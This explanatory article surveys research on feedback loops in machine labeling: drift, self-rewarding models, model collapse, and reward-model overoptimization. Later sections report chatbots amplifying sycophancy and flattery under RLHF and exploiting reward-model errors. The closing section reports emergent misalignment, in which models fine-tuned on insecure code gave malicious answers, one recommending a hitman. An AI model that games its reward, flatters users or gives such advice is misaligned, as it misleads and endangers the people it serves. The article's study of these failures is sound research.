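In experiments, how far the first model departed from its training data was a good guide to how far later models drifted. Taori and Hashimoto trained image classifiers on a dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs. When the model supplied 80% of new labels, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over about 90 rounds. Accuracy improved by 1.6% over the same period because the dataset was growing, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the drift.

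Labeling people by gender went much worse. In pictures of activities that the dataset associated mainly with women, 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model's predictions were 90% female. After 16 rounds, the predictions were 97% female when 80% of the labels came from the model, and 95% female when half did. For activities associated with men, the predictions became more male. Most of the shift came from the first model, before any of its own labels had entered the data. With δ at 20 points, even the limit for equal numbers of human and machine labels allows a rise of 40 points. A share that starts at 70% can rise by only 30, so the bound didn't rule out any possible increase.

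Taori and Hashimoto tested what happens without the condition by having GPT-2, a small language model, complete sentences. They counted quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text. Human continuations averaged 0.1 quotation marks. When the model generated text by beam search, which searches for a highly probable sequence of words, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over the rounds and exceeded the theoretical limit. With random sampling, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Deliberately overfitting the beam-search model to its training data made it behave more like a sampler and lowered the final average to 0.8, but its text was less coherent and it memorized more of the training data.

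### Models that grade their own answers

A chatbot can supply both the answers and the judgments in such a loop. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) began by training Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 model-written examples of grading. They had kept only the gradings that ranked responses in the same order as people had.

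In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded every answer three times on a five-point scale. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average grades and trained the model to favor the higher-graded one. The updated model then wrote and graded the next round's answers, so the judge changed along with the chatbot, whereas the usual method trains against a fixed reward model. The first round added 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942, with no new human judgments.

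| | Seed data only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers given full marks that people ranked best | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Average length of answers (seed model = 100) | 100 | 142 | 234 |

The second row matters most here because it measures the labeler's disagreement with human rankings. That disagreement fell from 21.3% to 18.3%, so on this measure the loop corrected more errors than it added. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the model judged better because it had improved at following instructions in general. That would fit the hopeful view that a capable model already has much of the concept and needs only some help using it.

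The growing length of the answers is a reason for caution, because judges tend to rate longer answers higher. The model may have learned to write at length partly because it gave longer answers higher grades, and GPT-4, which judged the contest, may have the same bias. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and preferred those from the later versions. But they did not test safety, and they stopped after two rounds of self-grading. The example with two kinds of mistakes shows how a loop can improve for two rounds and then get worse.

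### Forced choices between equal answers

Smaller models can deteriorate that quickly. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) ran self-rewarding loops on versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with about 7 billion parameters, a tenth the size of Yuan and colleagues' model. These models were poor at grading answers on request, so *CREAM* instead rewarded each answer according to how much more probable it had become since the start of training.

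One proposed explanation for this amplification is that the labels are overconfident. When two answers are about equally good, the model still labels one as better, and training treats this near-random choice as correct. The model then becomes more likely to make the same choice when it labels new pairs in the next round, so a random error turns into a systematic preference.

CREAM reduces the confidence of the labels. It has the current model and the previous version rank the same five answers to each prompt, and converts their average agreement into a number C between 0 (opposite rankings) and 1 (identical ones). Training then minimizes

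C × (loss with the chosen label) + (1 − C) × (loss with the label reversed).

If C is 0.9, training treats the preferred answer as better with 90% confidence. If C is 0.5, the two labels have equal weight and the model learns no preference. The same C applies to every pair in a round, so the method makes training more cautious overall but doesn't treat doubtful pairs differently.

| Average accuracy on five question-answering tests | Seed data only | After one round | After two rounds |
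|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, plain self-rewarding | 49.35% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| Llama 2, CREAM | 49.35% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| Llama 2, outside reward model | 49.35% | 58.86% | 59.35% |
| Llama 3, plain self-rewarding | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% |
| Llama 3, CREAM | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% |
| Llama 3, outside reward model | 80.24% | 83.09% | 82.12% |

For Llama 2, CREAM prevented the collapse but raised accuracy only about one point above where it started. An outside reward model, which also had access to the correct answers, raised it ten points. Llama 2, the weaker model, mostly lacked information that CREAM could not supply. Llama 3 was better at judging answers from the start, and with CREAM it ended slightly ahead of the version that used the outside reward model.

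Agreement between successive versions is also an imperfect sign of accuracy. For Llama 3, CREAM raised agreement (C) from 0.73 in the first comparison to 0.92 in the second, but the models still ranked no more than about 70% of pairs correctly. Mistakes that both versions share raise their agreement, so if every version of a chatbot wrongly rated blunt answers as disrespectful, CREAM would treat the preference against those answers as reliable.

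### What the guarantees for self-rewarding cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proved that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. In their analysis, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it. A round counts as a failure on a prompt if the model ends up giving its own most likely answer too little probability. They measure the quality of the starting model by

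κ = average of 1 / (probability of the most likely answer).

If the most likely answer to every prompt has a probability of 1%, κ is 100. After one round, the failure rate can be as high as roughly √(κ / n), where n is the number of training examples, so a model that gives its most likely answers low probabilities needs many examples. Over further rounds, the influence of the starting κ shrinks exponentially, and the remaining failure rate falls in proportion to 1 / √n as n grows.

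The proof assumes that the family of models under study contains the ideal result of training. It also assumes that, for every prompt and in every round, the most likely answer has at least some minimum probability and leads the second most likely answer by some minimum margin. These assumptions are common in learning theory, but a developer can't fully check the last two in advance because they concern how the model behaves during the loop.

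A more serious limit is that the theorem defines success as confidence in the model's own favorite answer. It guarantees this confidence whether or not people would agree with the answer. In the ideal version of the update, each new probability is proportional to the old one raised to a power greater than 1. Suppose the power is 2 and a model gives "disrespectful" a probability of 60% for a blunt but friendly message. The probability rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, without any new information about what users think.

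Fu and colleagues call the result a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its biases, which is too generous for the blunt message. The effect of the model's initial hesitation fades over the rounds, but a wrong favorite answer remains the favorite, and the model becomes surer of it. The theorem may help explain the gains of models whose favorite answers are mostly right, but it doesn't answer the question Mitchell and colleagues asked about NELL.

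### When the loop discards relevant variables

A loop can also worsen the selection of variables available to later models. Many statistical analyses start with far more variables than they can handle, so a screening step keeps those most strongly related to the labels and drops the rest. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) showed that labels from a repeated loop can make this step drop variables that matter.

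In their basic model, each generation's labeler learns from r examples with p variables, and r is smaller than p. With so few examples, it can recover only part of the relationship between the variables and the labels. If the variables are independent of one another, the average strength of the original signal after g generations is

(r / p)^g × original strength.

With 500 examples and 1,000 variables, the signal halves each generation, falling to about 3% of its original strength after five. Eventually the screening step can't separate relevant variables from irrelevant ones, and if the labels have no noise, its selection becomes purely random. If three of the 1,000 variables are relevant and the step keeps 100, the chance of keeping all three is then about 0.1%. When variables are correlated, an irrelevant one can rank above a relevant one before the signal has faded.

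Suppose the company switched to a simple classifier that used a fixed list of features, such as sentence length, greetings and words of encouragement. If the pseudo-labels reflected only curtness, screening might drop words of encouragement, which help distinguish a friendly blunt message from a contemptuous one. New human labels would then help little, because the classifier would no longer receive that feature. Large language models usually work from the whole text without an explicit screening step, so the result applies to them much less directly.

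Zhang and Chen tested three screening methods on a dataset with 71 samples and 4,088 measurements of gene activity. Over successive generations, all three methods selected variables increasingly different from those they had selected with the real labels. Predictions became worse even when the researchers trained the final model on real labels, which shows that the screening itself did damage.

Using real labels for half of the examples in each generation reduced the damage. Keeping all the earlier data gave the smallest losses on one measure, in which the final model also trained on the loop's labels. In theory, the two remedies have different weaknesses. A fixed share of real labels preserves some of the original signal, but a small sample can still be too noisy to reveal it. Accumulating data reduces the noise, but the signal depends heavily on the first batch of real examples. If that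 batch leads to the wrong ranking of variables, later generations only estimate the wrong ranking more precisely.

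## What do the model-collapse experiments show?

Whether developers keep or discard earlier data affects far more than variable selection, and it explains much of the disagreement about model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, in which each language model trained on text generated by the previous one.

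One experiment began with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then took each block of 64 tokens in the collection as a prompt and generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next generation of the model trained on that dataset and produced another one. The prompts always came from the original articles, so these models had more contact with human text than they would have had in a fully closed loop.

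The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. When later generations kept none of the original text, performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", though 20 doesn't match the 34 given for the first model. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 28 papers on collapse in *Position*, interpreted the curves in an earlier version of the study as rising, falling back and settling 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance worsened only slightly.

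Samples of the text look worse than these averages suggest. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model listed languages and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colors. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also more that the first model would never have produced. Discouraging repetition roughly doubled the perplexity, so repetition was not the cause.

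### Why rare cases disappear first

Sampling alone can remove rare material. Suppose every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, and each generation trains on 1,000 examples sampled from the one before. An expression that makes up one example in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next sample. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. An expression that makes up 10% of the data is practically certain to remain in the next generation, although its share drifts slightly. Over enough generations, this drift eliminates every expression but one, and each expression's chance of being the one left equals its original share.

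*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original data, so a word that occurs only once or twice could vanish within a few generations. Total collapse takes much longer. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number of generations required is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of variety. For web-scale data, that would mean trillions of models.

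### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that collapse follows from replacing old data, which developers rarely do. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a set of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of the same size, and they then trained a fresh model on either the new set alone or all the sets so far. Models trained on the new set alone became worse at predicting the original stories at every model size, while models trained on all the sets predicted them as well as before or better.

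Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with ever larger machine-written sets. Performance still declined, though more slowly. Keeping the original data therefore helped beyond making the training set larger.

The results for pictures of faces were less clear-cut. Under replacement, the generated faces converged on a single type. Under accumulation, major differences such as gender survived, but details such as glasses disappeared and the error still rose slowly. In the main experiment, the "real" data was machine-made, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories. The experiment measured how far later models moved from the first dataset, regardless of that dataset's quality.

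### The regression behind the bound

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference with a linear regression in which the models only label examples. This is closer to the company's situation than the experiments with stories and faces. Each example has d features, and its true label is a weighted sum of them plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T examples with true labels. It then relabels those examples, again with random noise, and the next model trains on the new labels.

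Let uᵢ be the error in the weights that the noise of round i would cause by itself. If new labels replace old ones, each model inherits the previous model's weights and adds the whole of the new error:

weights after n rounds = true weights + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

If labels accumulate, the newest batch is one of n. The other n − 1 batches together would reproduce the previous model's weights, so the new error counts for only 1/n:

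weights after n rounds = true weights + u₁ + u₂/2 + … + uₙ/n.

When the features are independent and equally variable, each u has an expected squared size of σ² × d / (T − d − 1). With a noise variance of 1, 100 features and 1,000 examples per round, this is 100/899, or about 0.111. Errors from different rounds are independent, so their expected squared sizes add up. After n rounds, replacement gives a total of 0.111 × n. Accumulation gives 0.111 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), where the sum in brackets stays below its limit of π²/6, about 1.64.

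| Rounds | Error if new labels replace old ones | Error if larger and larger new sets replace old ones | Error if all labels accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 11.1 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| No end | no limit | no limit | 0.18 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended this bound beyond linear regression. Even so, accumulation here only limits the increase in error. A developer who stopped after the first round would have an error of 0.11, lower than any later figure in the table. The machine-made labels add no information about the true weights, and the regression leaves out the similarities among examples that let a student model correct its labeler's errors.

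### What accumulation does to a human seed

The first error, u₁, comes from the human labels and keeps its full weight in every later round in both formulas. Under accumulation, it makes up about 61% of the long-run total (0.11 out of 0.18). Keeping the old labels reduces the error that later rounds add, but it doesn't remove chance errors in the seed set.

A fixed bias behaves the same way. Suppose the people who labeled the first examples misunderstood the concept, so that their labels follow the true weights plus a constant error b. The first model learns the true weights + b + u₁. Every later model starts from there, so b appears in both formulas with its full weight:

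expected squared error = b² + random part.

If b² is 0.5, the error after ten rounds is 1.61 with replacement and 0.67 with accumulation. With 10,000 examples per round instead of 1,000, the limit on the random part of the error under accumulation falls from 0.18 to less than 0.02, but the bias still contributes 0.5. Accumulation protects against drift from the seed set, but it does not correct a misunderstood concept. If the company's guidelines define respect as greetings and thanks, keeping the original 500 judgments in every training set preserves that definition.

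Much of the theory of model collapse leaves out bias. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), for example, assumes unbiased models, so its results cover only errors from limited samples.

New human labels can dilute the bias if the labelers understand the concept correctly. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that estimates an average from all the data so far, when each new batch mixes natural and machine-made examples. Their equations imply that about 35% of an initial bias remains after ten rounds if half of every new batch is natural, and 82% if only a tenth is. The random part of the error also fades. If at least half of the new data is natural, doubling the number of rounds roughly halves this random error. If only a tenth is natural, the number of rounds must eventually grow about 32-fold to halve it.

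### How much harm a small share of wrong labels does

According to Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. In their regression, "synthetic" examples have ordinary features but labels that follow a different rule from the true one, so their result applies to labeling quite directly. If p is the share of such examples and c² the average squared gap between the two rules, then for a large number n of examples

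error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c².

The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not, because a student that fits both kinds of labels learns a blend of the two rules that lies a fraction p of the way toward the wrong one. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong collapse, meaning that beyond some point more data no longer helps.

With 1% synthetic data, the minimum error is only 0.0001 × c², a ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone. With 100 features and both σ² and c² equal to 1, the dataset would need a million examples before the ordinary error fell to that level. A student that gives yes-or-no answers may do even better, because a wrong label on only 1% of similar examples need not change its answer.

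The company is at the other extreme if it trains on 500 human judgments and a million pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labeled share, p, is then 99.95%, and the human judgments reduce the minimum error by only about 0.1%. The company could give the pseudo-labels less weight, but Dohmatob and colleagues found that when real data is plentiful relative to the number of features, the best weight for synthetic data approaches zero. The company wanted pseudo-labels because 500 judgments are not plentiful for a language model.

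Using a larger model did not reliably reduce the harm either. Among language models trained on machine-written stories, those with 18 or 24 layers did better than one with 12 until the training data reached about 10 to 30 billion tokens, and worse after that. The researchers also trained simple networks to recognize handwritten digits from another network's noisy labels, and the wider networks did worse. This fits the finding that a student model able to represent more of the labeler's error reproduces more of it.

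### When keeping the data is not enough

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) describe conditions under which accumulation works for models that generate data. They studied maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the model that makes the training data most probable. They assumed standard conditions, including that small changes in a model's parameters cause only small changes in its output. Under these conditions, every generation stays close to the truth with high probability, even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided that the number of examples per generation grows slightly with the number of generations.

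Without that smoothness, accumulation can fail at the second model. Barzilai and Shamir constructed a case in which the first model is almost perfect but gives a tiny probability to a region with no real data. There is a fair chance that at least one of the examples it generates lands in that region. Some of the available models concentrate very sharply on a single point, and one of these becomes the best fit once the stray example is added to the training set, even though all the real data is still there. The construction is artificial, and the researchers doubt that such a failure could happen without this kind of extreme sensitivity.

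NELL, the web-reading program, kept every entry it accepted and still drifted. The regression assumes that each round's errors are random and independent of earlier ones, but NELL's wrong entries led it to make more mistakes.

Amin and colleagues found another failure in a simple classification task where people always label correctly. Suppose the first sample of 500 messages misses a rare kind of message. For the affectionate teasing in a regional dialect, the chance of this is 37%. If the first model then mislabels that kind, every later batch contains some wrong labels from the model and some correct ones from people. A student that follows the majority recovers only if the correct labels come to outnumber the wrong ones.

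If the model supplies a share α of the labels that is above one half, the wrong labels have at least a 2α − 1 chance of staying ahead forever. With 90% machine-made labels, that chance is at least 80%. If the first guess is wrong half the time, the overall chance of a permanent mistake is at least about 15%, even though people supply correct labels in every round.

Amin and colleagues also described a way to correct the model's errors. Any label that contradicts the previous model's prediction must have come from a person, so the learner can use these contradictions to find where the model is wrong. In their analysis, the error then shrinks toward zero for any α below 1. The method assumes that people never make mistakes, so it would treat a misguided guideline as correct. A company that records the source of each label could identify the human ones directly.

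### Models that train on one another

Developers often train models on the output of several models, including other companies'. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent these arrangements as networks, with an arrow from each data source to each model that trains on it. They say a model collapses when its error becomes arbitrarily many times larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data.

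In this analysis, only fixed sources keep a network of models stable. A fixed source can be a supply of natural data or a frozen model, which no longer changes. A group of models that train only on one another drifts without limit, and so does every model that learns from the group.

In one example, three models train on one another, and a fourth trains on natural data plus the output of one of the three. All four collapse. The fourth collapses even if most of its training data is natural, because the rest comes from a model that keeps drifting. By the same rule, a steady supply of natural data to any one of the three would stabilize them all. In another example, a frozen model keeps a group of students stable, but if it starts learning from one of them, it and all its students collapse.

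A frozen model counts as stable because it doesn't change, even if it is wrong about the concept. If the company froze its labeler and trained every later student on that labeler's output, no student would collapse in this sense, but all of them could wrongly learn that blunt messages are disrespectful.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a model has collapsed even when they agree on the measurements. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature. In one dispute, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had not kept rising. The Wikipedia experiment is similar, since its perplexity leveled off while strange new text appeared.

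Several of the definitions have a counterpart in labeling, and the company would need a different check for each.

| What researchers call collapse | Counterpart for the company's labels |
|---|---|
| Error on real data rises at all, rises sharply, or rises without limit (three definitions) | The student agrees less and less with users |
| Variety shrinks toward zero | Nearly every message gets the same label |
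| More data helps less than it used to | Adding pseudo-labels stops improving the student |
| Distinct groups merge or disappear | The student treats blunt and contemptuous messages alike |
| Rare cases disappear | Affectionate teasing gets the label of whatever it resembles |
| Invented data appears | None, unless a model also writes the messages |

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that error will not rise catastrophically or without limit in large models trained on the web, because real and synthetic data accumulate there and developers keep improving their filters. They expect some rare material to be lost but could not say how much. Schaeffer and a senior co-author also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the forecast does not independently confirm those results. The optimistic part of the forecast concerns average error, which would hardly change if the company's student model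 misjudged 0.2% of messages.

### From generated text to labels

In their survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) treat collapse as mainly a problem of generative models. When a model writes the training text for the next model, rare kinds of text can vanish from the data. When a model only labels messages that people have written, the rare messages stay in the dataset however often the loop repeats, but they can lose their correct labels. New human judgments can restore those labels, whereas lost text has to be collected again.

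The drift in the regression also depends on fresh noise in every round. A company usually records the labeler's most likely answer instead of drawing one at random. Without the added noise, every later model in the regression would have exactly the first model's weights, and the error would stay at 0.11, or at 0.61 with the bias included. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when a model trained with a penalty on large weights repeatedly learns from its own noiseless predictions, the penalty at first reduces overfitting and eventually shrinks the predictions to zero. They always sampled their own models' output at random and left deterministic output for later study.

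The two kinds of loop combine when a chatbot writes responses and also grades them, as in self-rewarding training. The chatbot could then write fewer blunt but friendly replies, making them rarer in the data, and keep giving the wrong grade to those that remain.

Developers use synthetic data on a large scale without the collapse that the early experiments seemed to predict. Lambert associates collapse with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model. He writes that developers can largely avoid it by adding human data, using several different models, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. He also reports that stronger models now write better answers than most people could at that scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

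This experience is good evidence against a general breakdown, but much weaker evidence about misunderstood concepts. Much of this data comes from a stronger model teaching a weaker one, which need not involve many rounds of a model learning from itself. A chatbot could write fluently and solve difficult problems but still treat every curt reply as an insult. Removing duplicates wouldn't correct that wrong definition of respect, and using several models would help only if they didn't share it.

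## How does further training enlarge a small labeling mistake?

A labeling mistake can also grow within a single round of training if developers use the labeler's scores to choose or reward a chatbot's responses. Both uses favor responses the labeler overrates.

### Picking the best of many

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling, in which a chatbot writes n responses to a prompt and the labeler picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the labeler wrongly gives its top score to 1% of responses, and no other response scores as high. A wrong response then wins whenever the n candidates include at least one:

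chance of a wrong winner = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Candidates | Chance that a wrong response wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% |

The labeler is wrong about 1% of responses in every row. If it also gave the top score to another 9% of responses, all of which deserved it, and broke ties at random, a wrong response would win at most 10% of the time, however many candidates there were. The damage therefore depends on how common mistakes are among the highest-scoring responses, which the overall error rate doesn't measure.

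Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes both methods, using an objective equal to expected reward minus τ times the distance from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/τ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If 1% of responses have an undeserved one-point advantage, their share rises to about 3% when τ is 1, 60% when τ is 0.2, and over 99% when τ is 0.1.

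For any behavior, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, they proved that

change in frequency = covariance(behavior, e^(score/τ)) / average of e^(score/τ).

When τ is large, training makes a behavior more common if responses with it score higher on average, and less common if they score lower. When τ is small, a few extreme scores can determine the direction of the change. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are direct and score 0, and half are padded with pleasantries. Of the padded replies, 95% score −0.5, but the most effusive 5% score 3. The average padded reply scores lower than a direct one, and with τ at 2 the padded share falls slightly, to 49%. With τ at 1 it rises to 61%, and with τ at 0.5 to 95%. A company that tested only gentle training, with large τ, would conclude that its labeler discouraged padding.

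Shapira and colleagues point out that optimization can amplify such a bias but doesn't create it, so its source must be the learned reward. In their experiments, the learned reward often favored agreement over correction, and the size of the reward gap predicted which way the chatbot's behavior shifted.

### When the true score rises and then falls

Optimizing an imperfect score usually helps at first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when it stops helping. Because human judgments would have cost too much, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, then optimized a chatbot to score well according to the smaller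 models.

The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far a chatbot's probabilities have moved from where they started. The gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d),

where α reflects the initial gain and β how quickly it turns into a loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the peak comes at about 150 candidates. The gain is 1.0 there and shrinks to 0.66 at 60,000 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

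Random errors in the score can't explain the decline. If the score is the true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, then

expected true gain = apparent gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the variance of the noise is one-third that of quality, three-quarters of the apparent gain is real, however far optimization goes, so the true score rises more slowly than the apparent score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute declines in the true score mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then apply that rule to answers that are already far too long.

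More labels raised the gold score and reduced the later damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped only if the added ones were new, not repeats. The company's 500 judgments would fall well short of 2,000, but that threshold may not apply to a modern labeler that needs only a prompt, like the grader that Mu and colleagues tuned on 518 responses.

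Larger reward models had a lower β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. A larger chatbot started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalizing distance had the same effect as stopping training early, since the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty. The researchers warned that this could depend on their training settings.

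Replacing the reward model k times during training, each time with one trained on fresh comparisons, should add β × d × log k to the final score, so each replacement adds less than the one before.

All these results measure damage from copying the gold model imperfectly. Gao and colleagues stress that they leave out any difference between the labels and what people want. If the company's guidelines define respect as greetings and thanks, that mistake is part of the gold score, and more padding would appear on the curve as an improvement.

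### What later work has changed

Other papers report the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length changed the results at a given distance but did not remove the decline. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the same rise and fall across training methods and model sizes.

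A labeling mistake doesn't always grow, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount. Its rankings are still correct, so picking the highest-scoring of many responses does no harm. The paper cites an analysis in which the true score can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

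Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of human comparisons and K the KL divergence that training is allowed to reach, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K).

K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. Beyond that point, the comparisons can't support further optimization, and the chatbot may exploit errors in the score. In a test of this rule, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 pairs, which were used to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

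The possible improvement grows very slowly as labels are added. In the simplest version of the upper bound on improvement, a million comparisons allow only about 45% more gain than 500 do. The company's million pseudo-labels don't count as a million comparisons, because they add no new information about users. The theory also assumes that the comparisons reflect people's real preferences, apart from random noise.

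Larger models may still help. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), larger judges and larger chatbots were both associated with higher gold scores, but the comparison covers only 16 configurations, and the paper does not present the fit as a universal law.

### From a weak correlation to a strong preference

The mistakes that optimization exploits can begin as slight tendencies in human labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list formatting ("structure"), technical jargon, flattery or excessive agreement ("sycophancy"), and vagueness.

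In 2,500 comparisons from the data used for four open reward models, people chose the response with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two responses had it. When only one contained jargon, they chose that one 54.4% of the time.

A 54.4% preference for responses with jargon corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.18 points under the standard formula for reward models. A reward model that has learned this advantage always ranks the response with jargon higher when two responses are otherwise equal. If a chatbot used jargon in half its responses before training, ideal training would raise that share to about 85% with τ at 0.1, and to 97% with τ at 0.05. This can happen without any new mistake, because ranking turns a small advantage into a fixed choice and optimization then acts on that choice.

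To test real models, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses so that each pair differed mainly in one feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The four reward models and three commercial language models used as judges clearly preferred several of the features, choosing the structured response 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1%. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

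On average, the features had a slightly negative correlation with people's choices in these pairs (−0.12) and a clearly positive one with the reward models' choices (+0.36). List formatting is a weaker example of a mistake than its 89.5% suggests, because people also preferred lists in the controlled test, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. Jargon is a better example because the training data favored it only slightly. The study doesn't prove that the training data caused the whole effect, because the reward models started from language models that had their own tendencies.

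The proposed correction adds examples that break the correlation. GPT-4o rewrote rejected responses to include one of the features, and the reward models were trained on pairs in which the original chosen response was still preferred.

| Disagreement with the human majority | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | fell by 22.8 points |
| Jargon | fell by 17.1 points |
| Length | fell by 3.4 points |
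| Structure | rose from 12.6% to 17.3% |
| Sycophancy | rose from 40.6% to 44.4% |
| Average of all five | fell from 39.4% to 32.5% |

Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The correction backfired on structure and sycophancy because the reward models had not been overvaluing either. A developer therefore has to know which feature is causing trouble and how much people like it. If the company penalized bluntness, for example, it would make its existing mistake worse.

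More raters wouldn't necessarily remove a bias in the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could push many raters' choices in the same direction, and averaging would preserve that shift. They propose ways to test this but report no measurements.

### Spread beyond the labeled concept

The mistakes described so far affect only the concept being labeled, but training on bad examples can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws and no warning about them. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.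 One answer recommended that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment and first reported it in early 2025.

The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that four model families, including Qwen3.5, lost alignment after the same training.

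A control experiment by Betley and colleagues is the most relevant to labeling errors. It used the same flawed code, but the user asked for it openly, for example to teach a security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. The researchers concluded that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not only their content.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that training on bad answers in a narrow task can strengthen a malicious character within the model. A language model learns many kinds of character, including malicious ones, from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious one makes the bad answers more likely, which training rewards, but it also makes the model behave badly elsewhere. The researchers found an internal feature that was active in all their misaligned models and responded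 to text by morally dubious speakers. Artificially increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the affected models.

Broad misalignment also appeared in a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Wrong scores can therefore be enough to cause it, even without bad examples to imitate.

### How much bad data it takes

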